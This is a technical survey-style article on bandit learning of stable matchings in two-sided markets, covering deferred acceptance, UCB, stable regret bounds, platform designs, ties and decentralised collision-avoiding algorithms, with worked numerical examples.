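# Learning Stable Matchings by Trial and Error in Two-Sided Markets, and What It Implies for AI Agents

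## Stable matching, bandit learning and the market that joins them

In a two-sided market, participants on one side pair up with participants on the other, and a pair forms only when both agree. Examples include markets that match students with colleges or freelancers with clients. Economists and computer scientists have studied these markets since the 1960s, mostly assuming that participants already know whom they prefer. Newer research drops this assumption and studies participants who learn by repeated trial. They pair up, see how the match turns out and choose again, while everyone else does the same and sometimes gets in the way. AI agents are systems built on a language model that search, propose, negotiate or accept on a user's behalf. They face a version of this problem whenever several of them look for counterparties in one marketplace without knowing in advance who will suit their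 users.

Learning stable matchings by trial and error draws on two older theories. Stable matching theory describes which pairings hold together when everyone's preferences are known, and multi-armed bandit theory describes how a single learner should try out options of unknown value.

### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

In this field, the participants who propose are *players* and those who receive proposals are *arms*, a term bandit theory borrowed from slot machines. A matching gives each player at most one arm and each arm at most one player. A *blocking pair* is a player and an arm who both prefer each other to their current matches. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair.

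Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), motivated stable matching with a student who prefers college A to the college that admitted him, while A prefers him to a student it has already taken. If he transfers and A lets the other student go, both he and A are better off. An assignment that leaves such a deal open is unstable. When everyone to be paired comes from a single pool, there may be no stable assignment. Gale and Shapley give the example of four boys choosing roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, the third's is the first, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever is paired with the fourth boy will want to leave, and one of the other two will always prefer him to his current roommate.

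With two sides a stable matching always exists, and Gale and Shapley proved it by giving a procedure that finds one. The procedure is *deferred acceptance*, and with players proposing it runs like this:

1. Every player proposes to its favourite arm.
2. Every arm that has proposals holds on to the one it likes best and rejects the rest. It makes no final commitment yet.
3. Every rejected player proposes to the next arm on its list. Each arm compares the newcomers with the player it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the others.
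4. Step 3 repeats until no rejected player has anyone left to ask. Each arm then accepts the player it is holding.

One of Gale and Shapley's own examples, relabelled here, has four players and four arms with these rankings, best first:

| Player | Ranks arms | Arm | Ranks players |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | a1 | p4, p3, p1, p2 |
| p2 | a1, a4, a3, a2 | a2 | p2, p4, p1, p3 |
| p3 | a2, a1, a3, a4 | a3 | p4, p1, p2, p3 |
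| p4 | a4, a2, a3, a1 | a4 | p3, p2, p1, p4 |

At the first stage, only a1 receives more than one proposal. Both p1 and p2 propose to it, and it keeps p1. The rejected p2 goes to a4, which drops p4 for p2. Then p4 goes to a2, which drops p3, and p3 goes to a1, which drops p1. Finally, p1 tries a2, is rejected, and matches with a3. The initial conflict over a1 has displaced all four players, leaving p1 with a3, p2 with a4, p3 with a1 and p4 with a2. This is the only stable matching in this market, and nobody on either side gets a first choice.

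The final matching is stable. Suppose a player prefers some arm to its final match. The player must have proposed to that arm earlier, and the arm must have rejected it for a player it liked better. An arm only replaces its match with a player it prefers, so it also prefers its final match to the player it rejected, and the two are not a blocking pair. The procedure ends because no player proposes to the same arm twice. With n participants on each side, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 stages.

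When a market has several stable matchings, the outcome can depend on which side proposes. Gale and Shapley showed that every proposer does at least as well under deferred acceptance as under any other stable matching. The proof is by induction. An arm is "possible" for a player if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose no player has yet been rejected by a possible arm, and arm a rejects player p for a rival. Players propose in order of preference, so the rival likes a better than any other arm possible for it. If a stable matching paired a with p, the rival would do worse than a. Since a also prefers the rival to p, the two would block that matching, which contradicts its stability. So a was not possible for p.

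Each arm, on the receiving side, ends up with its *worst* stable match. Suppose arm a ends up with p but has a partner it likes less in some other stable matching. In that matching, p must have a different arm, which p likes less than a because a is p's best stable match. Then p and a would prefer each other to their partners and block the matching, so it could not be stable. There may also be stable matchings between the two extremes. In another of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three participants on each side, one stable matching gives all the proposers their first choice, another gives all the receivers theirs, and a third gives everyone their second choice.

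### One learner and many options

Deferred acceptance needs complete rankings. A participant that doesn't know its own ranking has to build one from experience, and the standard model of that task has a single learner. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, known in American slang as "one-armed bandits", and must keep deciding where to put the next coin. Each of the K options gives a random reward with a fixed mean that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees only the reward of the option it tried, which is called *bandit feedback*. The central difficulty is that every round spent exploring a doubtful option is a round not spent on the option that looks best.

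The usual score is *regret*, the reward the learner would have collected by choosing the best option every time, minus what it expects to collect. Write Δⱼ for the *gap*, the difference in mean between the best option and option j, and nⱼ(T) for the number of times the learner has chosen j after T rounds. Then

$$R(T) = \sum_j \Delta_j \, \mathbb{E}[n_j(T)].$$

Each choice of a worse option costs its gap, so keeping regret low means choosing worse options rarely.

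A learner that always picks the highest average so far can go badly wrong. One unlucky early draw from the best option may put it off that option for good, and since it never goes back, it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule avoids this by adding a bonus for ignorance. In round t the learner picks the option with the largest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{3 \log t}{2 n_j}},$$

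where the first term is the average reward from option j so far and the second is a margin that shrinks as samples accumulate. An untried option counts as infinitely promising, so the learner tries everything once. In round 1,000 the margin is about 1.02 for an option with ten samples, 0.32 for one with a hundred and 0.16 for one with four hundred. Halving the margin takes four times the data.

The dependence on gaps comes from this square root. Unless the samples are unlucky, a worse option can win the comparison only while its margin is at least half its gap, Δ. Setting the margin equal to Δ/2 and solving for the number of samples gives 6 log T / Δ². Each of those samples adds Δ to regret, so the option contributes about 6 log T / Δ in total. For rewards between 0 and 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem gives this amount plus 3, which covers the unlucky runs.

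With a gap of 0.5, the formula allows about 221 tries of the worse option over 10,000 rounds, for a total loss in reward of about 110. Over a million rounds, it allows about 332 tries, so the loss grows by only half when there are a hundred times as many rounds. With a gap of 0.1, though, it allows more than 5,500 tries over 10,000 rounds.

The chance that averages based on n samples put two options in the wrong order falls exponentially in nΔ². If a learner stops exploring after n samples and has the order wrong, the mistake reduces its reward in all the remaining rounds, up to T of them. To limit the expected loss, the chance of error has to be around 1/T. This takes on the order of log T / Δ² samples, so the learner has to explore more as T grows.

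A cleverer rule can't avoid this logarithmic growth in regret. Ren and Zhang (2024) recount in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* that earlier work had shown how to drive *average* regret to zero, but the best achievable rate was unknown until Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins established a lower bound in 1985, in the same paper that introduced upper confidence bounds. The proof compares two cases. In the first, option 2 is worse than the best option. In the second, option 2 has a slightly higher mean than any other option, and everything else stays the same. A learner that samples option 2 too seldom can't tell which case it is in, so if it does very well in the first, it must do badly in the second. Any rule that performs decently in both has to keep sampling option 2, and the number of samples must grow with log T.

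### The market that joins them

*Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market* (Das and Kamenica, 2005) first posed the problem of many bandit learners choosing among options that can refuse them. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2020) gave it the mathematical form that most later theorems build on.

Their market has N players and K arms, with N no larger than K so every player can be matched. Player i has a mean value μᵢ(j) for each arm j but doesn't know these values. Each arm has a fixed ranking of the players. In every round, each player proposes to one arm, and each arm accepts the proposer it ranks highest and rejects the others. If arm j accepts player i, the player receives a noisy reward with mean μᵢ(j), while rejected players receive zero. The matches dissolve after each round, and everyone proposes again.

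A *collision* occurs when several players propose to the same arm in the same round. In many other bandit models with several learners, none of the colliding players gets a reward. Here the arm accepts the proposer it prefers most, who gets a reward, and the others get nothing. The rejected players also learn nothing about what the arm is worth to them, because a player updates its estimate of an arm only after a successful match.

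Liu and colleagues use online labour markets as their motivating example. The players are employers, each with a stream of similar tasks, such as labelling pictures. The arms are workers, who can do one task at a time and choose among offers by pay or familiarity. Employers learn how good a worker is from finished work, while workers already know what kind of task they like.

A lone gambler only has to find the best machine, but a player in this market may also need to put its second and third choices in the right order, because it may not get its favourite arm, as p1 did not in the market of four above. So the gaps that matter include those between any two arms that a player might have to choose between. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) measures how hard a market is to learn by the smallest gap between any two arms for any player.

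Liu and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether players know the arms' rankings. Their introduction describes the rankings as unknown to the players at the start, while their formal model calls them fixed and known. Later work tends to assume that players know them. Lin, Mauras and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets*, call this "a mild and common assumption" and justify it by interviews and entrance exams that have already produced the rankings. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) assumes the rankings are public. The assumption seems reasonable for a school that admits by exam score, but it is much less natural for a freelancer with private tastes.

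### Two yardsticks for regret

A lone gambler's yardstick is the best machine. That won't do in a market, because two players may want the same arm and only one can have it. Liu and colleagues instead compare each player with what it would get in a stable matching under the true preferences. Since there may be several, they define two kinds of *stable regret*. Let m̄(i) be player i's best stable match and m̲(i) its worst. After T rounds, the *optimal* stable regret is

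$$\overline{R}_i(T) = T\mu_i(\overline{m}(i)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[X_i(t)],$$

where Xᵢ(t) is the reward player i receives in round t. The *pessimal* stable regret has the same form, with m̲(i) in place of m̄(i). The optimal yardstick is the more demanding one. If a market has just one stable matching, the two coincide.

Both can be negative, which never happens to a lone learner facing fixed average rewards. Suppose players p1 and p2 both prefer a1, and a1 prefers p1. The only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. If p1 tries a2 for a round, p2 can match with a1 and expect more than its benchmark, the average reward from a2.

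The smallest market in which the benchmarks differ has two players and two arms. Gale and Shapley used it to show that no assignment can give everyone their first choice. Player p1 prefers a1 and p2 prefers a2, but a1 prefers p2 and a2 prefers p1. In this example, a first choice is worth 1 to a player and a second choice is worth 0.5.

If p1 is matched with a1 and p2 with a2, both players have their favourite arms, so neither will join a blocking pair and the matching is stable. Matching p1 with a2 and p2 with a1 is also stable, because although each player would prefer the other arm, each arm already has its favourite player and would refuse to switch. Deferred acceptance takes a single stage to find the first matching when players propose, or the second when arms propose.

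Suppose the market spends 100 rounds in the second matching. Each player expects to collect 100 × 0.5 = 50. Its best stable match would have brought 100, so its optimal regret is 50. Its worst stable match would have brought 50, so its pessimal regret is 0. The table includes two other ways the market could spend the 100 rounds.

| What happens for 100 rounds | Player | Expected reward | Optimal regret | Pessimal regret |
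|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players have their first choice | p1 and p2, each | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| Both players have their second choice | p1 and p2, each | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both players keep proposing to a1 | p1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both players keep proposing to a1 | p2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An algorithm that guarantees low pessimal regret may therefore leave both players with half of what they could have had, for as long as the market runs. One player can't fix this by trial and error alone. If p1 leaves a2 to try a1 while p2 stays with a1, a1 rejects p1, which earns nothing that round and learns nothing about a1's value. The players reach the better matching only if they both switch in the same round.

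### Value and willingness

That failed attempt by p1 involves two unknowns that are easy to confuse. The first is how much p1 would value a1, which p1 can learn only from the rewards it receives after a1 accepts. The second is whether a1 will accept, which p1 can learn about from acceptances and rejections. A rejection in this model means that a1 received a proposal from someone it ranks higher, so p1 learns nothing from it about how good a match with a1 would have been.

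Bandit learning and stable matching each leave one of these out. In a standard bandit problem, the learner can pull any arm, so it only has to learn the arms' values. Gale and Shapley's paper opens with the problem of willingness. A college can't tell how many offers to make, because it may not know where else an applicant has applied, how he ranks the colleges, or which others will admit him. Deferred acceptance removes this guesswork by having each proposer ask in order of preference and move down its list when refused. But the procedure assumes that everyone knows their own preferences. And in a market of repeated rounds, a refusal uses up the round, so proposers again have to guess who will accept them.

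A learner that records every rejection as a reward of zero combines an arm's value and its chance of accepting into one number. Suppose one arm is worth 1 to a player and accepts 30% of the time, while another is worth 0.5 and accepts 90% of the time. Their combined scores are 0.3 and 0.45, so the second arm is the better choice for the next proposal. But the acceptance rates depend on who else is proposing. If a strong rival leaves the market, the first arm may start to accept every time, and a player that kept only the combined score would continue to underrate it. For this reason, Das and Kamenica kept separate estimates of the value of a date and the *acceptance probability*, the chance that the other person will agree to it.

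Most of the theorems concern value, meaning how much an agent would like a match. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes the basic model in most of the literature as a market where one side doesn't know its own preferences and the other side, the arms, is certain of its rankings. It treats markets where both sides are unsure as an extension. When people talk about learning from rejection, they mean learning about willingness, or whether the other side would accept. A freelancer who has had ten bids turned down has learned something about their standing with clients, and perhaps about the competition, but nothing about which of the ten jobs they would have liked.

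## When a platform makes the matches

The simplest way to prevent collisions is to have one party assign all the arms. In the centralised version of the market, players send their rankings of the arms to a platform that already has the arms' rankings of the players. The platform gives each player a different arm, so no player wastes a round being rejected. Liu and colleagues analysed two such platforms, both of which receive the players' rankings but not the rewards behind them.

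### Explore, then commit

The first platform begins by rotating the players through the arms. With three of each, p1 might take a1, a2 and a3 in turn while p2 takes a2, a3 and a1, and p3 takes a3, a1 and a2. After h full rotations, which take hK rounds, every player has sampled every arm h times. The players then rank the arms by average reward and submit their rankings. The platform runs deferred acceptance once, with players proposing, and repeats the resulting matching until the last round.

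The players' rankings don't have to be perfect for this to work. An error matters only if a player ranks an arm above its best stable match when that arm is really worse. If no player makes this mistake, any arm that a player ranks above its best stable match is one it truly prefers. In the players' best stable matching, that arm has a partner it likes better, since otherwise the matching would not be stable. So this matching is also stable under the submitted rankings, and deferred acceptance gives every player a match at least as good.

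Write Δ̄ᵢⱼ for how much less arm j is worth to player i than its best stable match. Liu and colleagues proved that player i's optimal stable regret after T rounds satisfies

$$\overline{R}_i(T) \le h\sum_{j}\overline{\Delta}_{i,j} + (T-hK)\,\overline{\Delta}_{i,\max}\,NK\,e^{-h\Delta^2/4}.$$

The first term is the loss from the rotation. The second covers the remaining T − hK rounds. In each of these, a bad matching loses player i at most Δ̄ᵢ,max, its largest such gap. The rest of the second term bounds the chance that any of the N players submits a harmful ranking of the K arms. The Δ in the exponent is the smallest positive gap, across *all* players, between a player's best stable match and a worse arm.

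More rotation raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting h to (4/Δ²) log(1 + TΔ²N/4) balances them and gives regret on the order of K log T / Δ². With five players, five arms, 10,000 rounds and reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, a smallest gap of 0.2 requires 622 samples of each arm, or 3,110 rounds of rotation. A smallest gap of 0.1 requires about 9,700 rounds, nearly the whole run.

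The formula also requires someone to know Δ in advance, which Liu and colleagues consider implausible. A lone learner can avoid this by watching its own data and exploring until the evidence is good enough, but this platform can't because it doesn't see the rewards. The rotation also makes players sample even the arms they already know they dislike.

### One player's small gap, another player's large loss

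A lone learner's regret grows with 1/Δ, while the bound above grows with 1/Δ². A lone learner loses less from each mistake as the gap shrinks. In a market, one player's mistake may instead harm another player, whose loss need not shrink with that gap.

Liu and colleagues show this with two players and two arms. Player p1 prefers a1, player p2 prefers a2, and both arms prefer p1. The only stable matching gives each player its favourite. Since p1 gets whichever arm it ranks first, p2 gets a2 only if p1 correctly works out that it prefers a1 to a2. (The paper's text states this comparison the wrong way round, but its list of preferences has it right.)

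Suppose a1 is worth only 0.01 more than a2 to p1, while a2 is worth 1 more than a1 to p2. After 100 samples of each arm, with the same noise as before, p1 still has about a 47% chance of ranking the two arms wrongly. If the platform then commits to a matching for another 10,000 rounds, p1's expected loss is about 47 and p2's is about 4,700. Getting p1's chance of error down to 1% would take more than 100,000 samples of each arm, and p1 has almost no reason of its own to collect them.

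If p1's gap is smaller than about 1/√T, even T rounds are too few to settle its ranking reliably, and p2's regret can grow in proportion to T. The usual fallback for a lone learner therefore fails here. That fallback, explore-then-commit with a suitable fixed amount of exploration, keeps a lone learner's regret on the order of T^(2/3) whatever the gaps are, because a wrong choice adds little regret when the gap is too small to detect.

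### Ranking by upper confidence bound

The second platform does not need Δ or T. In every round, each player ranks the arms by the upper confidence bounds defined earlier, and the platform runs deferred acceptance on the new rankings. A player explores an arm by ranking it high.

For this method Liu and colleagues bound the *pessimal* stable regret. In its simplest form, the bound for player i is

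$$\underline{R}_i(T) \le \max_{\ell}\underline{\Delta}_{i,\ell}\left(6NK^2 + \frac{12NK\log T}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

The factor in front is the most player i can lose in one round compared with its worst stable match. The bracketed term is an upper bound on how many rounds can end in an unstable matching. Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms for any player, which is a stricter measure than the one for explore-then-commit.

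The number of unstable matchings grows only logarithmically because each one gives some player another sample of an arm it has ranked too high. Suppose the platform matches player p with arm b, but under the true preferences p and a better arm, a, form a blocking pair. Arm a would accept p, so the platform could produce this matching only if p ranked b above a, which means p has a higher upper confidence bound for b. The match gives p another sample of b, which shrinks the margin on b. As with a lone learner, this can happen only about 6 log T / Δ² times for a given pair of arms. In all other rounds the matching is truly stable, and every player gets at least its worst stable match.

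The constants are large. With three players, three arms and a smallest gap of 0.05, the bracket comes to about 398,000 for a run of 10,000 rounds, so the bound is weaker than the trivial one that assumes the maximum loss in every round. It becomes informative only after roughly 570,000 rounds. A more detailed version of the theorem, which counts only the mistakes that matter in a particular market, can be much tighter. If every player has a favourite arm that also ranks that player first, each player gets the same guarantee as if it were learning alone. *Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong, 2024) tightens the general analysis for markets that meet a condition ensuring a single stable matching. The regret there is on the order of N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ, so the number of arms no longer multiplies the 1/Δ² term.

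### A mistake that never gets corrected

A platform that is always close to some stable matching may still be stuck on a bad one. Liu and colleagues' example has three players and three arms:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
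| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

With correct rankings, each player proposes to a different arm and gets its first choice. Now suppose that p1 and p2 rank correctly but p3 puts a1 above a3. Deferred acceptance then runs as follows:

1. Players p1 and p3 both propose to a1, and p2 proposes to a2. Arm a1 prefers p3 and rejects p1.
2. Player p1 proposes to a2, which prefers it to p2 and rejects p2.
3. Player p2 proposes to a1, which prefers it to p3 and rejects p3.
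4. Player p3 proposes to a3, which accepts.

So p3 ends up with a3, its true favourite, and its mistake costs it nothing. Players p1 and p2 each get their second choice.

These proposals take place inside the platform's calculation, and players receive rewards only from the final matching. So p3 gets another sample of a3 and none of a1. Its margin on a3 shrinks while its margin on a1 stays wide, and p3 keeps ranking a1 first. A lone learner that overrates an option will try it and discover the mistake, but p3's high ranking of a1 leads only to a rejection.

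Players p1 and p2 can't fix this by changing what they submit, because as long as p3 proposes to a1 first, a1 will have an offer from someone it prefers to p1. The resulting matching is stable under the true preferences. Player p1 would rather have a1, but a1 prefers p2. Player p2 would rather have a2, but a2 prefers p1. This is the players' worst stable matching, so their pessimal regret doesn't grow, while their optimal regret grows by a fixed amount every round. Liu and colleagues found that the optimal regret of p1 and p2 grew linearly in simulations where consecutive arms differed in value by 1 for p1 and p2, and a1 and a3 differed by only 0.05 for p3.

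Explore-then-commit avoids this problem because its rotation makes p3 sample a1 whether or not a1 would have accepted p3. Forcing players to explore is therefore better for optimal regret than letting them decide whether to explore, provided someone can choose the length of the rotation.

### Whether players gain by misreporting

Both platforms rely on rankings that players could falsify. In a single run of deferred acceptance with players proposing, no player can get a better match by lying about its preferences. The same is true of explore-then-commit, because players don't choose what they sample and the platform uses their rankings only once. When players submit UCB rankings repeatedly, a player might do better by distorting what others learn and then exploiting their mistakes.

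Liu and colleagues proved a limit on such gains when only one player deviates and the rest submit honest UCB rankings. If the deviator gets an arm it prefers to its best stable match, the matching must be unstable, so it has a blocking pair. If every blocking pair involved the deviator, the market could resolve them one at a time, in an order known to end in a stable matching, without ever leaving the deviator worse off than at the start. The deviator would then have a stable match better than its best stable match, which is a contradiction. So at least one blocking pair involves an honest player, who has ranked its arms wrongly and is collecting the samples that will correct the mistake. The deviator can therefore make such gains only on the order of log T times.

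When there is only one stable matching, a player who misreports alone gains at most on the order of log T in total over T rounds, so its average gain per round shrinks toward zero. The result is weaker when there are several stable matchings. It still limits how often a player can do better than its *best* stable match, but it doesn't rule out a player misreporting to move from its worst stable match to its best, which could bring a gain in every round. Liu and colleagues left open whether this can happen, and the proof doesn't cover groups of players who misreport together. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, assume that participants report truthfully.

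### Ties and near-ties

Guarantees that grow with 1/Δ² are of little use when a player values two arms almost equally, which almost always happens in a large market. If a player's values for 20 arms are random between 0 and 1, the closest two are on average about 0.0025 apart. Across 20 such players, the smallest gap Δ averages about 0.00013, which makes 1/Δ² about 58 million.

Exact ties are worse, even for more recent algorithms that don't need to know Δ. In these algorithms, players explore until their confidence intervals separate, and only then run deferred acceptance. In *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference*, Kong, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that the intervals of two equally good arms never separate, so exploration never stops. They checked the proofs of earlier algorithms for general markets and found that only two regret bounds still hold when there are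 ties. One is the bound for explore-then-commit with a known gap, and the other can grow exponentially as the gap shrinks.

Ties in players' preferences also create a difficulty that more data would not remove. *Stable Matching with Ties* (Lin, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) describes a market with three players and two arms. Both arms rank p1 first, p2 second and p3 third. Player p1 likes the arms equally, p2 wants only a1, and p3 wants only a2. If p1 takes a1, then p3 gets a2 and p2 gets nothing. If p1 takes a2, then p2 gets a1 and p3 gets nothing. Both matchings are stable. With ties, there may be no stable matching that is best for all players, so the benchmark for optimal regret can be impossible to meet.

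Kong and colleagues respond by measuring regret against each player's worst stable match and letting the *arms* propose. Each player looks only at the arms that propose to it, discards any that its data show to be worse than another, and takes the least-sampled arm that remains. Players don't have to decide when to stop exploring, because the choice between equally good arms doesn't matter and further samples will eventually reveal any difference. Regret is on the order of NK log T / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest nonzero gap. Exact ties therefore don't increase the bound, but a gap as small as 0.0001 still makes it very large.

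In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, Basu (2025) asks which comparisons a platform needs to settle. Confidence intervals give each participant a partial ranking, with some pairs still undecided. A matching is *super-stable* if it is stable however the undecided comparisons turn out. In each round, Basu's platform plays a super-stable matching if one exists and otherwise uses the round for rotation. The method also works when the arms have to learn their own preferences. The main term in its regret bound is 96K log T / Δ_A², where Δ_A is the *admissible gap*. Each set of comparisons that is enough to certify some stable matching has a smallest gap, and Δ_A is the largest of these smallest gaps.

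The admissible gap can be far larger than the smallest gap. In one of Basu's examples, player i has two nearly equal favourites, arms i and i + 1, and every other arm is worth much less to it. But arm i + 1 ranks player i last, so matching each player with the arm of the same number is stable whichever favourite player i prefers. If the favourites differ by 0.01, the smallest gap is at most 0.01 while the admissible gap is about 0.97, which makes the 1/Δ² factor more than 9,000 times smaller. This improvement doesn't occur in the two-player market where p1's small gap hurt p2 so much, because the stable matching there depends on the comparison that is hard to make.

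Both methods also use the weaker benchmark. In the three-player market above, each arm has a different favourite player. If arms propose, every player receives one proposal and accepts it. If the platform already knows the arms' rankings, it can certify the same matching as super-stable before any player has sampled an arm. Either way, p1 and p2 get their second choices in every round. Their pessimal regret is zero, even though they never learn that they would prefer a different arm.

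### Settling for approximately stable

Lin and colleagues keep the more ambitious benchmark but aim for only a fraction of it. A player's *optimal stable share* is the most it could get in any stable matching. One matching may not satisfy everyone, so the platform alternates between several. If all of them must be stable, then in some markets with N players, some player gets only 2/N of its share. If the platform may also use unstable matchings, it can guarantee every player a fraction of its share on the order of 1/log N, and no method can do better in general.

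Their procedure makes m copies of every arm, where m is about log₂ N + 2, and runs deferred acceptance once on the enlarged market. Players matched to first copies form one matching, those matched to second copies form another, and so on. Each player appears in one of these m matchings, with an arm worth at least its optimal stable share. The platform then picks one of the matchings at random. With 1,000 players, m is 11, so a player's expected value is at least one eleventh of its share, which is modest but much better than 1/500. A player can't improve its expected outcome by misreporting its preferences.

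When values are only estimates, the platform can aim for *ε-stability*, which ignores a blocking pair unless the player would gain more than ε by switching. The guarantee then falls by at most ε. For the learning problem, Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches. The platform rotates players through the arms for a limited time. If the confidence intervals separate, it runs ordinary deferred acceptance; otherwise it uses the copying procedure.

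Deciding how long to rotate is difficult. Lin and colleagues proved that an algorithm which handles ever smaller gaps exactly must do worse when there are true ties, even against the reduced benchmark. Their proof uses two markets, each with four players and four arms. The markets differ only in the value of one arm to the top-ranked player, which changes what the other three players could hope to get. The platform must sample that value often enough to tell which market it is in, but too much sampling reduces another player's reward. If the rotation lasts on the order of T^(2/3) rounds, regret against the reduced benchmark grows at about the same rate. But the constants are again large, so with four arms and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees a switch to exact deferred acceptance only when the smallest gap exceeds about 0.37.

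Instability can also be measured in money. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis build on *subset instability*, the smallest total subsidy that would leave no pair wanting to break away, and extend it to markets where matched participants then play a game against each other. In the ordinary matching case, if participants on both sides rank by upper confidence bounds, total instability over T rounds is at most on the order of √(TNK), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the gap, because near-ties need only tiny subsidies.

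That property is useful, but the measure can miss large individual losses. In the two-player example, p1 might be matched with a2 by mistake when a1 is worth 0.01 more to it. A subsidy of 0.01 to p1 makes this matching stable, so its instability is 0.01 per round, even though p2 loses 1 per round.

### When values depend on features

All these models assume that an arm's value to a player never changes. On a freelance platform, though, each new job has its own budget, deadline and required skills. In *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets*, Lin and colleagues describe each arm in round t by a list of features xⱼ(t), which the platform sees before it makes the match. Player i's value for the arm is θᵢ · xⱼ(t), where the weights θᵢ are fixed but unknown. The platform learns how much each player cares about each feature, so a match with one arm also helps it estimate that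 player's values for other arms. But rankings can change from round to round, and a slight change in one player's values can rearrange the whole stable matching.

When features come from a fixed distribution, the algorithm first checks whether any available pairing would reveal something new about a player's weights. If so, it arranges as many of these pairings as it can at once. Otherwise, it runs deferred acceptance on the estimated values. It also keeps a guess of the smallest gap between values, counts the rounds in which confidence intervals overlap, and lowers the guess when there are too many such rounds. Regret is on the order of log² T / Δ², where the smallest gap is at least Δ in most rounds, so the bound still holds despite occasional near-ties.

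A changing market can be easier to learn than a fixed one, because a near-tie between two arms soon passes when features change instead of recurring in every round. Suppose the chance that some player has two arms within Δ of each other is at most proportional to Δ. Learning the values to accuracy Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, and unresolved near-ties then affect on the order of ΔT rounds. These two numbers are roughly equal when Δ is about T^(−1/3), for a total of around T^(2/3) rounds. Lin and colleagues proved an upper bound on optimal regret at that rate, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound. The upper bound holds whatever the typical gap, which is impossible in a fixed market.

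Lin and colleagues also consider features that follow no distribution, as when clients on a procurement platform rewrite their job descriptions to exploit contractors' bidding habits. An adversary could then produce a near-tie in every round, which brings back the earlier difficulty with near-ties. They therefore use a mixed benchmark. In rounds with clear gaps, they compare what each player gets with what it would get from its best stable match. In the other rounds, they compare it with a fraction of the most the player could get in an approximately stable match. Against this benchmark, regret again grows as about T^(2/3).

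## Collisions when no platform coordinates

In many marketplaces, no platform collects rankings and assigns matches. Each player decides where to propose without knowing the others' choices, so several may collide at the same arm. The rejected players receive no reward that round and don't get to observe the arm's value.

### What a collision costs

Suppose N players each pick one of K arms uniformly at random, and all arms rank the players in the same order. An arm accepts the player ranked k only if none of the k − 1 players above it picked the same arm. The chance of this is

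$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{k-1}.$$

With ten arms, that is 1 for the first-ranked player, 0.66 for the fifth and 0.39 for the tenth. The first player needs about 1,000 rounds to collect 100 samples of every arm, and the tenth needs about 2,600.

Random proposals never do much worse than this. With as many players as arms, the last-ranked player's chance of success falls toward 1/e, or about 0.37, as the market grows. But players stop proposing at random as they learn. If ten players learn that they prefer the same arm and all keep proposing to it, nine of them get nothing.

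Running ordinary UCB and recording each rejection as a reward of zero doesn't solve the problem. Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman (2020), in *Dominate or Delete*, give an example with two players and two arms, where both arms prefer p1. Arm a1 is worth 1 to each player. Arm a2 is worth 0.5 to p1 but only a small amount, say 0.1, to p2. Player p1 soon settles on a1, so p2 should settle on a2. But p2's average from a1 is close to 0, and UCB has to distinguish this from a2's average of 0.1. For a gap that small, the UCB formula allows more than 5,500 proposals to a1 over 10,000 rounds. As a result, p2 would lose over half of the total reward of 1,000 it could have earned from a2.

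### Conflict-avoiding UCB

A player can do better by watching its rivals. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, assume that players can't talk to each other but can all see, after each round, which player won each arm. Each player also knows which rivals each arm prefers to it. Their algorithm, *conflict-avoiding UCB*, gives every player the same instructions:

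1. In the first round, propose to a random arm.
2. In each later round, repeat the previous proposal with probability λ, whether or not it succeeded. This is the random delay.
3. Otherwise, list the *plausible* arms. An arm is plausible unless, in the previous round, it accepted a rival that it prefers to you.
4. Propose to the plausible arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
5. If the arm accepts, update your estimate of its value. If it refuses, leave the estimate alone.

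The third step uses the last round to predict the next one. If every arm prefers p1, then p1 learns as if it were alone and proposes to its favourite arm in all but about log T rounds. It will therefore usually choose the arm it won last time, so p2 benefits from avoiding that arm.

If a player prefers a plausible arm to its current match, the two form a blocking pair, and the player tries to resolve this by proposing to the arm. Once the matching is stable and players rank their plausible arms correctly, no player has a reason to switch arms.

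Without the random delay, though, players can keep colliding indefinitely. In Liu, Ruan and colleagues' two-player example, both players prefer a1. Arm a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, so the only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. Suppose there is no delay (λ = 0) and both players start with a1.

| Round | p1's plausible arms | p2's plausible arms | Both propose to | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
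| 1 | any | any | a1 | p1 |
| 2 | a1, a2 | a2 | a2 | p2 |
| 3 | a1 | a1, a2 | a1 | p1 |
| 4 | a1, a2 | a2 | a2 | p2 |

In round 2, p1 has never sampled a2, so its upper confidence bound for a2 is infinite and it tries a2. It loses to p2 and gets no sample, so the bound stays infinite and p1 tries a2 again in round 4. The same happens to p2 with a1 in the odd rounds. Each player gets its stable match every second round and nothing in between, losing half its stable reward for as long as the market runs.

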